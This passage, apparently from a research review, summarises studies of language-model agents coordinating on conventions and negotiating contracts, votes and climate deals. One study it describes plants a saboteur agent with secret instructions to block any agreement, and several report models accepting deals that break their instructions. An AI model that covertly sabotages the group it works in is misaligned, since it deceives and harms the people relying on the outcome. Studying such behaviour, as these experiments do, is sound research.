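| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Here, a group has settled when the number of names in use stops falling, even if several remain. Clustered groups with long memories settled fastest because each neighbourhood quickly agreed on its own name and kept it. Longer memory left more names in use on both kinds of network. Agents that linked separate neighbourhoods matched least often because their partners used different names, and more of these differences persisted when memory was long.

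The agents' choices fit fictitious play better than reinforcement learning. They tended to pick the name their partners had used most, even when another name had earned them more. The countries in Smead and colleagues' model follow a similar rule, but copying a partner's name moves two agents toward the same choice instead of making them overcorrect.

Designers can also divide a group by how they pair its agents. Many systems send messages to agents that seem similar. When Saab and Abdallah did this with mixed groups drawn from four models, only 21 of 126 runs with memory ended in consensus. The number rose to 31 when they kept the same participants in each round but paired them at random, and to 78 when they also spread the same number of meetings more evenly. Leaving agents out was therefore a larger obstacle to consensus than pairing similar agents.

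Some mixed groups stayed divided even though agents based on different models met often and each model coordinated well in groups of its own. Most naming-game studies use the same model for every agent in a group, so their results may not show how agents from different developers would coordinate. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95 per cent of 240 sampled situations. However, such close agreement does not guarantee that mixed groups will coordinate, because Flint and colleagues' results show that small differences between models can grow as agents interact.

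### Agreeing without any history

Agents that meet only once cannot learn from each other, but they may still find the same answer obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work equally well if both chose it.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compared models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. When told only to pick an answer, models matched each other more often than people did. People caught up when told to coordinate. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people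 were clearly better on the Nottingham ones. There, the models tended to choose whatever was central, while people used a wider range of cues.

More reasoning did not help models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on its list, which fails when the partner's list is in a different order. Asking models for the option most salient to humans changed little, but asking for the most culturally relevant option raised their scores to the human level or above. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, so two agents from one developer may agree immediately when agents from different developers would not.

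### Shared behaviour and shared expectations

Agents that behave alike may do so for different reasons, and those reasons affect what happens when one of them deviates. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, distinguish empirical expectations, about what others usually do, from normative expectations, about what others ought to do. Empirical expectations are enough in a naming game, because an agent that expects its partners to say Q benefits from saying Q too. A treaty may need normative expectations if its members can gain by cheating.

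A September 2026 study used a public goods game. Twelve agents played in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and could put some into its group's shared fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four agents, so each token contributed returned only 0.4 to the agent who gave it. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for every agent to give nothing. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable.

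Over 20 rounds, the agents' answers about the typical contribution and the acceptable contribution moved closer together, but they agreed more about the typical one. When agents could talk before contributing, the spread of answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for the typical contribution and from 1.01 to 0.32 for the acceptable one. An agent whose contribution differed from its own stated expectations usually moved towards them in the next round.

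Asking the agents for their expectations raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model, and was the only change that helped all four models. The agents saw their earlier answers when they next chose, so some of the agreement between their answers and their actions comes from the experiment's design. Muralidharan and colleagues also caution that the answers are responses to a prompt, not direct evidence of what a model represents internally.

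They then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose prompts set the acceptable contribution at half the group's level. When the replacement happened in round 20, the newcomers had almost caught up with the rest five rounds later, but when it happened in round 10, a gap remained. These newcomers adapted, unlike the committed agents in the naming game, so the recovery does not show that a norm would survive agents designed to resist it.

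### Agents that write their own protocol

In the naming game, agents choose from a list of possible conventions, but working agents may have to invent one. Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed a system for this, called Agora, in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Agents in Agora use ordinary language for rare requests. For more frequent ones, they can agree on a written protocol and follow it with code, which is cheaper than having a language model read every message.

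Agents that know different protocols can also fall back on ordinary language and still work together, though at a higher cost. This makes a mismatch less harmful than in the naming game, but it also gives agents less reason to settle on one protocol. Pairs or clusters of agents could each keep their own, as the neighbourhoods in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks did. The agents also have little reason to disagree about a protocol as long as it saves both sides about the same amount.

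## Language-model agents negotiating over several rounds

Agents in a naming game have nothing to bargain over, because every name suits them equally well. When parties negotiate a contract or a treaty, each offer affects who gets what, and the talks can fail even if everyone wants a deal. They can fail because no deal is better for every party than walking away, because nobody thinks of proposing such a deal, or because someone proposes it and another party refuses. Better negotiating helps only if an acceptable deal exists. In experiments, researchers set the payoffs, so they can decide in advance whether one exists.

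### Agreement between two parties, but later than predicted

In most experiments with two agents, one makes an offer and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. If a payoff loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay, the proposer has to offer the responder nine tenths of what a proposer can expect, because a responder who refuses becomes the next proposer. A proposer's expected share x then satisfies x = 1 − 0.9x, so x is about 0.53, and the responder accepts at once. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that this is the only equilibrium without empty threats when both sides know everything about the game. Theory therefore gives a single outcome to compare with what agents do, unlike in the Nash demand game, which has many equilibria.

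Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language-model agents negotiate a supply contract. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether it could expect to sell about 80 units or about 40. The researchers compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs after every offer. In this equilibrium, if the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in the second round. The predicted average is 1.25 rounds.

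Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 240 times with a copy of itself. Efficiency is the two sides' joint profit as a share of the largest joint profit possible.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
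| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The agents nearly always agreed, and the stronger models found better contracts. But the flagship models also took the longest, so they did no better than the baseline models once there was a penalty for delay. The size of that loss depends on the penalty, which the researchers chose. In their harshest settings, one side lost 60 per cent of its payoff with every extra round, although a round between language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu therefore treat the last column as a stress test.

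The paper attributes the extra rounds partly to sellers' opening offers. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of making an offer that would separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones. But this can't be the main cause, because talks lasted about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99). Buyers opened with quantities close to the right ones (78 and 42 units), so the two sides were probably haggling over the payment.

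The agreements the agents reached also usually divided the profit differently from the equilibrium, in which the more patient side takes nearly everything. A buyer much more patient than the seller was predicted to receive about 91 per cent but got 71, and a much less patient buyer was predicted to receive about 13 per cent but got 40.

A high agreement rate can also hide bad deals. Baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, despite instructions to reject such offers. Flagship models never accepted one when they negotiated with copies of themselves. Nearly all the bad deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering.

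Errors in counting can distort agreement rates too. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) at first greatly overcounted failures in free-form bargaining because their program did not recognise some of the deals. In the corrected count, one model reached agreement in about 97 per cent of 30 trials and the other in 93 per cent. A fixed format for offers raised both rates to 100 per cent, but at this sample size that is only one or two more deals.

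### Knowing what the other side wants

Kang's proof, like fictitious play, relies on agents that predict a partner's choice and then respond well to the prediction. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models can predict a partner's choice without responding well to the prediction.

Two copies of Qwen3-235B, one as buyer and one as seller, bargained over a car and had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it, so both could gain by conceding on a term that mattered less to them in return for one that mattered more. In some trials, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to concede on them only in return for a concession on its own.

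An acceptable deal always existed because the two sides' limits overlapped. For example, the buyer could pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and the seller could accept between $25,000 and $55,000. In the scores below, 0 is the agent's walk-away point, which is the worst contract within its limits, and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
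|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The seller's loss was small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that having the list helped the seller.

The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues extracted each agent's beliefs about its partner from the reasoning that the model wrote before each offer, and by the middle of the talks more than 70 per cent of an informed buyer's beliefs were correct. The agents also acted on these beliefs, but when they moved an offer towards what the partner wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own main priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers who did not, with a difference of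 less than $1,000.

In the car negotiations, the final price closely followed the first price named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The likely cause is anchoring, a tendency to adjust from whatever number comes up first. Opening demands also carried over into the agreements in Smead and colleagues' simulation, but there the learning rule preserved the gaps between them. The evidence for anchoring is only a correlation, because the agents chose their own opening prices. An experiment that assigned those prices at random would be a better test.

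The researchers then made both agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. The deals came no closer to being efficient. Among informed agents, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, but a change of that size means little here because two runs of the same condition differed by about as much. With no list and no written plan, talks ended without a deal in 13 of 100 trials in the first run and 5 in the second.

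With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer. Its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so sellers were more consistently weak at using information than buyers were. Both sides were instructed in their prompts that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. This may have encouraged some concessions, but the same instruction to both sides does not explain why Qwen's sellers conceded more than its buyers.

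### Trust carried from one negotiation to the next

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience with the same partners helps. The same five agents negotiated 20 times in a row, over a new project each time. Each project had five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible packages. In each of up to 15 rounds, one agent proposed a package and the other four voted at the same time. The package passed if at least four of the five accepted it, counting the proposer.

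One of the five was a saboteur, with secret instructions to prevent any agreement. The other four were honest, and each had a private walk-away score. Between 7 and 10 of the 1,024 packages beat all four walk-away scores, so every game had an acceptable deal.

The agents kept no transcript from one game to the next. Each carried over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. After a game, it read the public record of proposals, votes and stated reasons, and updated its scores by one of three methods:

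- **Reputation formula.** The agent counts the helpful and unhelpful acts of each partner. A program adds these to the earlier counts, which lose a tenth of their weight after every game, and sets trust to (helpful + 1)/(helpful + unhelpful + 2).
- **Fixed measures.** The agent rates each partner on five measures, such as how often its vote caused a proposal to fail. The new score is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the latest rating.
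- **Free judgement.** The agent chooses its own criteria and updates the score in the same 70–30 proportion.

All three methods worked. In the groups with two hard bargainers (honest agents that hold out for more than their walk-away score), honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. The next table shows how often the groups reached a deal. The ranges cover the three methods, and "guidance" means that the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

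| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance | Random scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% | 55.5% |

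Trust scores without guidance never raised the agreement rate significantly. With guidance, Grok agents reached agreement much more often in groups with one hard bargainer. To find out why, Sarker and colleagues gave new Grok agents guidance along with the scores that unguided agents had formed. Agreement in these groups rose by 25.0 points on average, compared with 25.8 points when guided agents formed their own scores. The unguided agents' scores were therefore good enough to use, but the agents did not act on them effectively without guidance.

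Some of Grok's improvement may come from the guidance itself, because the rate rose to 55.5 per cent even with random scores, though that increase could be due to chance. The fixed measures reached 58.0 per cent, which shows little clear benefit over random scores. Free judgement and the reputation formula both reached 68.5 per cent.

### The deciding vote

The voting rule allows one refusal, and the saboteur uses it, so a deal needs every honest agent's vote. Suppose each of the three honest voters accepts an honest agent's proposal 55 per cent of the time, roughly the rate in the experiment. By hand calculation, the proposal passes with probability 0.55³, or 17 per cent. If the saboteur voted like the other three, it would pass 39 per cent of the time.

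In most failed games, an honest agent proposed a package that was good enough for all four, but only the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected it. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 per cent of the failed games for Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48 per cent for Grok agents. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur already, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive. Some agents concluded instead that the deal would fail whatever they did.

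That belief can sustain itself, because if an agent is right that another honest agent will also refuse, its own vote changes nothing. A group in which everyone expects failure is therefore at an equilibrium, though not a strict one. A near miss is not an equilibrium of this kind, because the agent that refused could have secured the deal by accepting. Refusing may still be sensible in an early round, since waiting carries no penalty in this game and a better offer may follow, but in the fifteenth round it only forgoes a gain.

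The hard bargainers were stubborn partly because their prompts told them to aim above their walk-away scores and to concede only once the others seemed unlikely to offer more. They rejected between 59 and 82 per cent of the proposals that beat those scores. Guidance helped Grok's hard bargainers infer that a saboteur would keep blocking and that holding out risked ending with nothing. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or set aside their trust scores in most of their deciding refusals, which would explain why guidance helped them little.

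### Whether other models do better

Some of the models that Sarker and colleagues tried usually reached a deal even without trust scores, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose groups agreed in 94.5 per cent of games, and GPT-5.4-Mini, whose groups agreed in 95.5 per cent. The researchers concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast because those models left room for improvement, so their main results describe agents that had difficulty with the task.

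GPT-5.4-Mini's agreement rate overstates how well it negotiated, because in 14.7 per cent of its agreements an honest agent accepted less than it would have got by walking away. With reasoning switched off, the same model agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but 67.8 per cent of those agreements had this error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made almost no such errors (0.5 per cent), so its agents could both find acceptable packages and vote for them.

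Stronger models also chose better contracts in Liang and Xu's study, but how the agents divided the profit depended more on which company made them. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received on average 70 per cent of the profit with Alibaba's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. All 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different companies ended in agreement. Mixing companies did much less harm here than in the naming games, probably because any profitable contract was better than none and an agent could see the offer before deciding.

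Cosentino and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2025, and even the flagship models in Liang and Xu's study were no longer the strongest available by October 2026. The finding that agents fail to use what they know about a partner is therefore the least certain to hold for current models.

### A climate agreement built from separate deals

Climate negotiators often build an agreement out of smaller deals, whereas a contract or a vote settles everything at once. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, turned a climate negotiation exercise into games built from such smaller deals. Participants had role-played countries and written position papers. GPT-5.2 extracted each party's goals and possible actions from these papers and estimated how much every party wanted or opposed each goal. The games have 22 players,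 45 goals and about 200 rounds.

In each round, one player chooses a partner and proposes a set of commitments for the two of them. The partner accepts if it expects to end up no worse off. Players can add commitments but never withdraw them, and they receive payoffs only at the end. A player's payoff is the sum, over all goals, of

value of the goal to the player × extent to which the commitments achieve it.

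A goal has negative value for a player who opposes it. Some goals count in proportion to the commitments made towards them, while others count only when every necessary commitment has been made.

Benac and colleagues used simple programs, not language models, as the negotiators in these games. The programs differed in what they assumed about the rest of the talks. The researchers compared the players' total payoff with what they would get by choosing their commitments on their own. The margins are standard errors.

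| What each player assumes | Total gain over no negotiation |
|---|---|
| Others will bring about the outcomes it opposes, unless a player they need would be harmed too | 26.6 ± 9.8 |
| Nothing more will happen | 18.9 ± 7.6 |
| It will get everything it wants in any case | −82.7 ± 51.4 |

Optimistic expectations produced the worst results. A player that expects to get what it wants anyway sees no value in a deal that would help bring it about, and considers only the harm the deal might do. It then turns down useful commitments, much as a country does in Chicken when it waits for the other to move. Beneficial deals were common in the climate games, so these refusals come from the players' expectations.

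The same caution helps when offers contain traps. In one example, a proposer offers its partner a package of a joint project that adds 30 to the partner's payoff and a concession that subtracts 25. A partner that looks only at the immediate payoff accepts, because it gains 5. A more careful partner refuses, because the proposer also wants the joint project and will probably agree to it later without the concession. In artificial games where most goals were harmful to the players, the optimistic assumption performed best or close to best.

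The ranking for the climate games is uncertain because there were only five games, apparently all versions that GPT-5.2 generated from the same papers, and the difference between the top two programs is well within the margin of error. The players also knew one another's preferences exactly, and the software made every commitment binding, as in RICE-N.

Benac and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on artificial games. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm from the four-country climate simulation, scored 46.0 below the baseline of no negotiation, and a method that explores before it sees any rewards scored 44.7 below. The program that looked only at immediate payoffs scored 7.6 above the baseline. But proximal policy optimization had just 250 practice games, with a reward only at the end of each, so its score may reflect the short training more than what such agents could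 learn.
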